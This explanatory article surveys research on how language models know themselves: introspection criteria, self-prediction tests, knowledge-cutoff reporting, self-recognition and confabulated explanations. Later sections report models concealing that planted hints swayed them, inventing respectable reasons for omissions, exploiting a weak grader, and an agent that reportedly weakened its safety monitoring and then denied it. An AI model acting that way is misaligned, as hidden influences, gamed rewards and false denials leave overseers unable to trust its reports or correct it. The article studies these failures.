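# How AI systems come to know their own capabilities: introspection, self-reports and self-measurement

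## The ways an AI system can learn about itself

AI systems built on language models routinely make statements about themselves, called *self-reports*. For example, a chatbot might name the company that made it, estimate whether it can solve a problem, explain why it gave an answer, or promise that it would never lie to a user. Some self-reports are false, and a true one may only repeat what a developer taught the model. Researchers who work on machine self-knowledge study where self-reports come from and how well they match the system's behaviour and workings.

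Developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet after release. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that this gap is worst for long tasks involving tools and several parties, because those cost the most to stage. Asking the model what it would do is far cheaper, but useful only if its answers are informative. A system that works unsupervised also needs to estimate its own abilities, if only to decide which tasks to hand back.

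### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. The result depends on the network's *weights*, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. A model can have anywhere from millions to more than a trillion of them. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides that training into two stages.

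In *pretraining* the network works through an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to raise this quantity:

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and $\Theta$ is the weights. The procedure makes each actual next token as probable as possible, given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Posttraining* turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good replies, then tune it towards the replies people prefer, commonly by training a second model to predict human ratings and using its scores as a reward. The assistant's name, tone and manners mostly come from this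 stage.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. Any other information it uses must fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, that maps a prompt to an answer and keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier turns with every new message. Those turns usually follow a *system prompt*, in which the company running the service gives the model's name, its task and any other information it needs.

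The network turns a prompt into a prediction through a *forward pass*. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back to them. The running total is the *residual stream*, which researchers often examine to see what a model represents partway through the pass. The numbers computed during the pass are the network's *activations*. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt, activations depend on the text the model is processing. Researchers usually mean activations when they refer to a model's internal states.

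An *agent* is a language model plus a surrounding program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness assembles prompts, passes the model's requests to tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is complete. It can also save files, so an agent, unlike a bare model, can have notes from last week. The notes only help if the harness loads them back into the context window.

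A model does not remember its own training, because training changes its weights without giving it a list of what happened. Pretraining usually uses teacher forcing, which supplies the true next token even when the model predicted a different one, so the model has hardly any output of its own to remember. In later training with rewards, the model writes its own replies. A bad score then shifts the weights slightly, and any surviving transcript is in the developer's storage, where the model cannot consult it.

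Models can have trouble retrieving even facts that their training text states outright. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a study of how models store facts, stresses that a model can memorise every sentence and still fail to extract the knowledge in them. When the training mixed biographies with questions and answers about some of the people in them, the model could answer questions about the others. A fact like "this model gives in to one wrong correction in six" is even harder to retrieve, since the training text may never have stated it.

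### Five sources of self-knowledge

Some of what a model can report about itself comes from **text about AI** in its pretraining data, such as research papers, news stories, complaints about chatbots and science fiction. It can learn from this text that language models invent references or flatter their users. Most of the text is older than the model and describes its predecessors and competitors. A model that reports having a common fault of AI assistants may therefore be right only because most assistants have that fault.

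**What developers taught or told a model** is a more specific source. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long document about the character it wants them to have. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the company uses this document to generate synthetic training data, including example conversations and rankings of replies. Teaching can also shape a model's picture of itself by accident. Askell and Carlsmith warn in *Claude's Constitution* that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They also concede that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so a model can repeat its developer's description faithfully and still be wrong about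 itself.

A model's **own internal states** are the source that has attracted the most argument. A self-report counts as *introspection* if it depends on the internal state it describes. Philosophers and psychologists still dispute what introspection amounts to in humans, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts, so researchers who study it in AI have to set out their own criteria. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has four:

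- The description is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase fails this condition, although it is right.
- The influence runs inside the network, and does not pass through text the model has already written.
- The model registers the state before putting it into words.

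The last condition is hard to pin down. Lindsey imagines someone stimulating the neurons that push a model towards saying "love" while it answers a question about its thoughts. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is correct, but the model could have produced it without first recognising the state.

*Looking Inward*, a 2025 paper by Felix Binder and colleagues, defines introspection as gaining knowledge that the training data neither contain nor imply. A system that could do this would have *privileged access*, a source of information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

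**A record of past behaviour** can be a transcript, a tool log, a table of test scores or a note in a file. An AI system needs no special ability to learn about itself from one. Lindsey mentions a model that notices a jailbreak (a trick that gets it past its safety training) because its own earlier replies look strange. Another reader of the conversation could draw the same conclusion.

Finally, a system can run **tests on itself**. An agent can attempt a practice problem and check the result. It can also give a fresh copy of its model *proxy scenarios*, which are made-up situations that stand in for the one of interest, and count how often the copy responds in each way. Learning from such tests, or from records, is called *self-measurement*. It takes more work than asking the model, and the proxies may be poor, but the evidence comes from what the model did.

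The wording of an answer rarely shows which source it came from. Pretraining text is full of people describing their own thoughts, which a model can imitate whether or not it can examine its own processing. The result may be *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding explanation that does not match the process it is supposed to describe. Lindsey experimented on activations because conversation alone cannot distinguish confabulation from genuine introspection.

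### What one can ask

"Does the model know itself?" is too broad to test. It breaks up into questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Which model are you, and who trained you? | The developer's records |
| What can it do? | Can you fix this bug? | An attempt, and a way to mark it |
| What does it tend to do? | How often do you give way to a user who is wrong? | Counts over many situations |
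| What is happening inside it? | Is a particular word on your mind? | Measuring or altering its activations |
| Where does it fail? | Which mistakes do you make without noticing? | A collection of its errors |

Researchers have studied several kinds of AI self-knowledge separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether a model can detect a concept that an experimenter has planted in its activations. It also lists studies of whether models know that they know an answer, can predict their own behaviour, and can describe habits they acquired in later training. A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may not succeed at another.

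Ability and tendency are the easiest pair to confuse. A tendency, or *propensity*, is how often a model behaves in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. It may concern only the model's response, such as whether an agent makes a forbidden tool call. Ability also depends on the world. Blandfort and Pawar note that when a model forecasts its exam score, it draws on knowledge of both what it will answer and what the right answers are. A model could foresee every one of its answers and still misjudge its grade. This difficulty is greater when a model is asked about its failures, because the missing knowledge that causes a mistake can also keep the model from recognizing it.

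### One question, five answers

Blandfort and Pawar turned the question "How often do you abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back?" into a two-turn test and ran it on twelve model configurations. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The user then insists that a different option is correct. The score for each subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up. For example, a model that gets 14 of 20 questions right and then gives up 7 of those 14 answers scores 50%.

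For the self-report, the researchers described the situation to the model and asked in how many of "100 situations like this" it would do it. The model could reply only with a whole-number percentage. Its answer is a *self-prediction*, a forecast of its own behaviour that researchers can score against what it then does.

Suppose the model answers 15%. If that figure came from text about AI, it is a guess about assistants in general, and the model should give about the same figure when asked about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you". If it came from what the developer taught the model, a longer answer would probably have added that the model stands by correct answers while staying open to new evidence. In that case, the low figure reflects the developer's aim, which the developer may or may not have achieved.

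An answer based on internal states is harder to describe. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation they have not tested directly, that a model's upcoming reply to one prompt is present in the activations of the forward pass that produces it, but that no single forward pass represents a rate across many situations. If they are right, the model has no internal state on which to base an answer about how often it gives way to pushback. The nearest substitute is to show it a real exam question with the pushback included, ask whether it would give way on that item, repeat this for twenty items and average the answers. If it predicted giving way on three of the twenty, the estimate would be 15%.

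An AI system with a record of its conversations could report something like "I switched in 31 of the 212 logged conversations where I had been right and the user objected." An agent could also test itself. It might write 40 questions with known answers, put each to a fresh copy of its model, object to the correct replies, and find that the copies abandoned 15% of them. Blandfort and Pawar used a more elaborate version of this test. One model wrote 25 scripted conversations for each kind of situation, the model under study went through each script twice, and another model judged its behavior.

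### What counts as a check

Whichever source produced the 15%, checking it requires a separate measurement, made by running the two-turn test on the same model with questions that played no part in producing the estimate. The model's settings must also be the same. Blandfort and Pawar treat a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and the same model with it switched off as two separate subjects. The test also needs enough trials. Seven reversals out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%, so the questions given to one subject could not confirm or refute much. Asking the model again does not help, since it may repeat the same wrong figure every time.

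The logged conversations and the agent's own test need further checks. A log may leave out conversations or come from an earlier version of the model. Someone also has to establish that the model's first answers were correct, because users who object are sometimes right, and the model is then not at fault for giving way. An agent that writes its own test may make it too easy, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

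An accurate self-report is not enough to show introspection. In the item-by-item version, a model might predict that it would give way on obscure questions, but anyone who reads the questions can see which ones are obscure. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore require a test that cannot be solved from cues in the input alone. Lindsey's requirement of causal dependence suggests another check, which is to alter the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Researchers still dispute what such experiments have established, and Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, calls the current results "fairly messy".

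A wrong self-prediction can also have more than one explanation. Blandfort and Pawar trace the steps at which error can enter. The researcher has to word the question well, and the model has to interpret it as intended, draw on some information about itself and fit the answer into the permitted format. The researcher then turns that answer into a prediction. The test also has to bring out the model's disposition despite sampling noise, and the scoring has to register it correctly. Comparing the prediction with the test result assumes that being asked does not change how the model behaves. So if a model predicts that it will give way 0% of the time and then does so half the time, it may have had no information about its own habits, it may have misread the question, or its training may have made it unlikely to admit any fault.

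## Self-description: what a model says it is and how it explains what it did

A model usually replies immediately and fluently when asked what it is or why it gave an answer. If it has run no test and consulted no record, the reply is a *self-description*, a general account produced from its weights and the text in front of it. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, name the main influences on such accounts: the human writing that models learn to imitate, the incentives in training on human feedback, and explicit instructions. They asked whether a system's statements could ever be evidence that it has experiences or desires. They judged such statements from 2023's models spurious but thought better training might change this.

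### What shapes the account

When a model writes "I want a glass of water", it is reproducing a sentence that people often write, which is not evidence of thirst. A model can also learn technical statements from text about AI, so it can discuss its layers or its lack of feelings in an expert's vocabulary. Its description would sound just as fluent even if it fitted a different model instead.

A model's description of itself sometimes fits a different model. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right model family every time, but GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, called itself Anthropic's Claude in half of its replies. The researchers could not test where the mistake came from, but text by or about Claude in GLM's training data would be enough to produce it.

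Developers can also train a model in how to describe itself. Suppose a company does not want its chatbot to claim feelings, and its human raters mark down every reply that does. Training then makes the model more likely to deny having feelings. Nobody examines the activations for something that might count as a feeling, so the model would learn the same denial whether or not it had feelings. If the raters preferred replies that described a rich inner life, the model would learn to produce those instead.

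If training rewarded either answer, the model might give it consistently across a hundred conversations, however the user worded the question. Perez and Long suggest consistency across contexts as one check on self-reports, but a trained denial could pass it. They mainly propose that developers limit such incentives, train models on questions about themselves that have known answers, and test whether accurate reporting carries over to questions that nobody can check directly.

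The system prompt is easier to change than the weights. If it gives the assistant a new name, the assistant will normally use that name in every conversation until someone edits the prompt. Without identifying information in the prompt, a model may fail to identify its own version. In its reasoning before answering a question from Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 described "gpt-5" as a fake name. Instructions can also change what a model reports about its knowledge, and a benchmark from late 2026 measured the size of this effect.

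### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's pretraining text stops at some date, its *knowledge cutoff*, which the developer usually publishes. The date matters in *backtests*, which judge a forecasting method by having it predict events that have already happened. A language model that has read about the outcome will seem to forecast it well. Some researchers guard against this by asking the model what it knows, or by telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these precautions work.

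The FinDendro benchmark contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. One prompt asks for the value, for example "What was U.S. headline CPI inflation in June 2023?", and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. A second tells the model to recall the value and lists each figure twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess, so the letter the model chooses gives both its answer and whether it claims to know it. A third asks for a prediction, again with paired options, and a fourth adds to the third an instruction to assume that today is May 31, 2023.

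Many of these facts are easy to guess, since inflation or a share price may barely move in a month. When scoring knowledge, the researchers therefore counted a numerical fact only if repeating the previous month's value gave the wrong answer. They gave equal weight to rises, cuts and unchanged rates among the Federal Reserve decisions. That left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

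| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 greatly underreported its knowledge. It answered that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly "guessed" 55.51. The gap was widest for share prices, where it picked the right one 59% of the time but claimed to know 5% of them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, claimed to know most of the facts but scored not much above chance.

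Some of GPT-5's "I don't know" answers may be reasonable. Picking the right price out of four is easier than recalling it, and someone with a strong hunch might fairly say they don't know. The 38% also covers all 2,226 facts, while the 76% covers only the harder 1,340. But a hunch that comes from having read the answer still invalidates a backtest. Qian and colleagues found that, among the facts GPT-5 said it did not know, it got 75% right for the period its knowledge covered and 33% for the period afterwards.

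Each model's knowledge was taken to end in the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. A similar rule dated the end of its claims to know things. For GPT-5, both dates fell in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's published cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, and Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. A stated cutoff describes the training data, and a model may not retain all of it. Even so, Llama's individual denials were the most reliable among the four large models, because it did little better than chance on facts it said it did not know. Smaller gaps between the two dates are less certain, because a different threshold widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six.

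Telling the models to answer as if it were an earlier date greatly changed how often most of them claimed prior knowledge, but had almost no effect on what they knew. GPT-5 went from claiming prior knowledge in 39% of its predictions to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%. A model may only be following instructions when it calls a remembered price a prediction, but the user still cannot tell from its answer whether it remembered the price. All four large models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

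### Whether a model recognises its own text

People can usually recognize an essay they wrote. A model has less to go on because it cannot remember writing anything. Bai and colleagues tested whether models can still recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts asked for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. All ten models then judged all the texts.

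The researchers asked each model whether it had written a given text. The right answer was "no" nine times in ten, so a model that always denied authorship would score 90%. The average score was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and no model scored above 90% on either. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok denied writing almost everything, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts. Gemini claimed few of the short texts but most of the long ones, although longer texts should contain more clues to their author.

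The researchers also gave the models a list of all ten candidates and asked which had written each text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, and random guessing would give 10%. On the long texts, only four models ever named themselves, and 97.7% of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those two families had written 40% of the texts.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. They often took good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude, and played down other model families. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it used the pattern "not merely X but Y". The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

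GPT-5 also leaned towards "no" in one case because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That sounds more like a rule of conduct than a failure of recognition, and Bai and colleagues concede that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition. Such training could explain the denials, but not why GLM claimed so many texts by other models. Earlier studies reported some self-recognition, but *Know Thyself?* describes their results as only slightly above chance.

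### Explaining a sum

When a model explains an answer it has just given, the question and the answer are still in its context window. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such explanation with the mechanism that produced the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95 without writing out any steps.

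To see how, the researchers built a stand-in for the model that does approximately the same work with *features*, units that often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features had contributed to the answer. Two groups had worked in parallel:

- One group dealt with rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92.
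- The other group dealt with the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and from there to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also traced the longer prompt that included this question and found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model acquired the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add without being shown a method, as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right.

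The reply is a confabulation, of a kind that psychologists had documented in people by 1977. A reader would have no reason to doubt it, because the school method also gives 95. However, this is only one example, and the tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in only approximates the real model, but they checked some of the features by intervening in the real one. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also helped the model predict the year in a journal reference. When they replaced it with a feature for adding two 9s, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

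*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model produces its explanation in further forward passes, which start from the finished answer and are not guaranteed to use the representation behind it. They might also use that representation without mentioning it. The transcript can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the computation.

Some explanations imply predictions that researchers can test from outside the model. If a model rated a film review negative because of the word "dull", changing that word should change the rating. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines such explanations by having a model edit a text to change its own decision about it. Larger models' edits changed the decision more often. Guiding the edits with rationales made them smaller and closer to the reasons people give, but less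 likely to change the decision.

A model can sound humble about its mistakes and still be badly overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess which answer a teenager had written, then revealed the truth and asked them to explain the error. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 opened its explanation by thanking the user in 108 of 114 sessions, yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. It could not carry lessons from one session to another, so this was not a fair test of whether it could learn from its explanations.

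### Admitting to a planted hint

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting the cause themselves. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their step-by-step reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The researchers added a hint about the answer to exam questions and checked how often models that used the hint mentioned it in their traces. Claude did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar finding from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Claude sometimes worked backwards from a hinted answer, finding intermediate steps that would lead to it.

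Later figures are higher, but it isn't clear that this is because models have improved. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions and used six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Three of these types attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and to a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

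Models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its 2025 figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new study used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a great deal. A single AI judge gave the 69.7% figure, while a procedure that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, a gap so large that neither figure means much on its own.

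By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers that a user would see. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt told the models to select an option and did not ask what had influenced them, so a short answer could leave out the hint along with the rest of the reasoning.

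Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, had three models write lists on which one item almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an outrageous reason, such as that the model must avoid Einstein because it hates humans. Others gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientists had misused his name. The models then left the item out of most lists, and the researchers asked them why.

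| Model | Admits the outrageous reason | Admits the milder reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise the models tended to invent a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. In the addition example, the model may have had no access to its real method. Here the real reason was in the trace, and Qwen3-235B could read the outrageous version as easily as the milder one. It repeated the milder reason but seldom the outrageous one, which suggests that its training in what an assistant should say shaped the explanation. DeepSeek-R1's rates may be too low, because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after every run with an inserted sentence. That would include the 44% of runs with a milder reason in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item and had no omission to explain.

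### Training models to confess

If training can discourage a model from admitting something embarrassing, it might also encourage the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore earns a higher score for its confession by admitting it.

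In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put a word count after each sentence, including "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the counts and failed.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calls these cases false negatives, and their rate depends on how often the model misbehaves. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its breaches.

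The researchers also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate over the same training, although an equally weak grader scored them. OpenAI explains that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one. It calls the work a proof of concept, and the experiments used relatively little computation and data.

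Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Training a model to be honest cannot give it knowledge it lacks. The model can also confess correctly without introspection, by rereading its answer and counting the words.

Omissions and false statements do more harm when they come from agents, because users may see only a final summary of hours of work. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. The following month, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding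 agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models often had the information but left it out.

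## Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

An outsider may be able to work out everything in an accurate self-report. Psychologists encountered this problem in people decades before anyone studied it in language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers controlled an influence on people's behaviour and then asked those people to explain their behaviour.

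In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named members of categories. Students who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

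Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports, but both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects. The students seemed to have picked plausible causes, as the observers had, without recalling their own mental processes.

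### When the observers do just as well

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the comparison more precise. Women read a long file about someone applying to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee at the interview, whether it mentioned a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five facts had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

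| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports of what had influenced their ratings of intelligence correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, but observers' guesses correlated 0.98, so the readers' accuracy alone is not good evidence of self-knowledge. Both groups could have drawn on the common belief that a strong academic record makes a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should credit people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than those of observers given a general description of the situation.

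Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the low ones are imprecise. The experiment also compared group averages, which can't show whether an individual reader knew about her own quirks. Critics later reanalysed the data with different statistical methods and found evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before the explanation, so people were explaining a choice they had not made. These explanations differed very little from the ones they gave for their real choices.

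Nisbett and Wilson thought people usually know better than any observer what they are attending to, feeling or planning, but not the mental processes behind these states. For example, people can give their mother's maiden name at once without knowing how they retrieved it. A person can also explain his own behavior better than a bystander just because he has more data. If he has always hated strangers slapping him on the back, he remembers earlier occasions that the bystander never saw. A fair test of self-knowledge therefore has to give the observer the same evidence.

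### What privileged access requires

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain privileged access, a term from philosophy, with the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others must rely on your face, your words or a physiological measurement. They say that a language model has *strict* privileged access to a quantity if two things are true:

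- An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably work it out.
- The model can access it, because its internal states encode it.

Accuracy alone satisfies neither condition. A model that predicts it will answer "2 + 2" correctly will be right every time, but so will anyone else who makes that prediction. If an observer predicts the model's behaviour equally well, that does not prove the model lacks access. Blandfort and Pawar point out that self-knowledge can only help to predict behaviour that varies between models. If every model would give the same answer, an outsider can predict just as well by assuming that this one will too.

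Aoki and colleagues designed an experiment to fit their definition, though it tests whether models can control an internal state, not whether they can report one. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The score came from a classifier that read the model's activations for a property such as positive sentiment, but the model wasn't told this. Because the sentence never changed, the model couldn't work out from the text what the score measured. In an earlier experiment, models chose their own sentences, so they could have raised a "morality" score just by writing about kindness. With the fixed sentence, four models showed small effects that were not consistent across models and datasets.

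### Binder's two-model test

Binder and colleagues applied the observer control to language models in *Looking Inward*. They trained a second model, M2, on the behaviour of the first, M1, to serve as the observer.

Suppose the question is "Name a country beginning with M", and M1 answers "Mexico". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask M1 to suppose that it had received this question and to give the second character of its output. The right prediction is "e", and M1 has to give it without writing the country's name first. The researchers train M1 on many such examples. They train M2 on the same examples, as facts about M1, and then test both on kinds of question that the training did not include. The argument runs as follows:

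1. M1 and M2 have seen the same examples of M1's behaviour.
2. M2 is at least as good as M1 at learning from such examples.
3. M1 still predicts its own behaviour better than M2 does.
4. So M1 is using information that the examples do not contain, and the likeliest source is M1 itself.

Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, managed 31.8%.

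Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o, acting as M2, predicted it. GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, which makes it less likely that it lost because it was a poor predictor. The researchers also swapped the roles, and GPT-4o predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. If GPT-4o were simply bad at the task, it should have predicted itself badly too. The swap also rules out the explanation that Llama is unusually predictable, because GPT-4o then had the advantage.

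M1 might also have memorised a description of its habits during training. To test this, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

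The advantage is narrow. For some properties, mostly of longer answers, M1 did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. M1 also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's follow-up question would sway it. Models scored 74.5% when predicting themselves and 76.5% when predicting each other. Training in self-prediction also did not clearly improve results on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broad test of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances.

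The failures on long answers suggest that M1 may make its predictions by running the task silently, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. It could arrive at "Mexico" partway through the forward pass and use the remaining layers to pick out the second letter. A single pass can produce the name of one country but probably not a whole story. Self-simulation would explain M1's advantage, because M2 cannot run M1's computation. But M1 would then be predicting its answer by computing it, without examining any of its own states. Singh and colleagues accept that this gives privileged access, but their stronger definition of introspection also requires the model to represent its own states as such. Self-simulation also would not tell M1 why it gives an answer.

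### Resemblance between models

Swapping the roles does not rule out the possibility that each model is good at predicting any model that resembles it, and therefore best at predicting itself. Llama and GPT-4o had different training data and may have learned from the examples in different ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to the two-model test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and report a study designed to control for resemblance.

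They tested 21 openly available models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". There are two ways to find out which sentence a model prefers. One is to read off the probability it gives each of them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other way to measure a model's knowledge of grammar is to ask it, for example, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measure how strongly it favours one answer, a quantity called $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$. If a model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow another model's, even when the other model is almost identical. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

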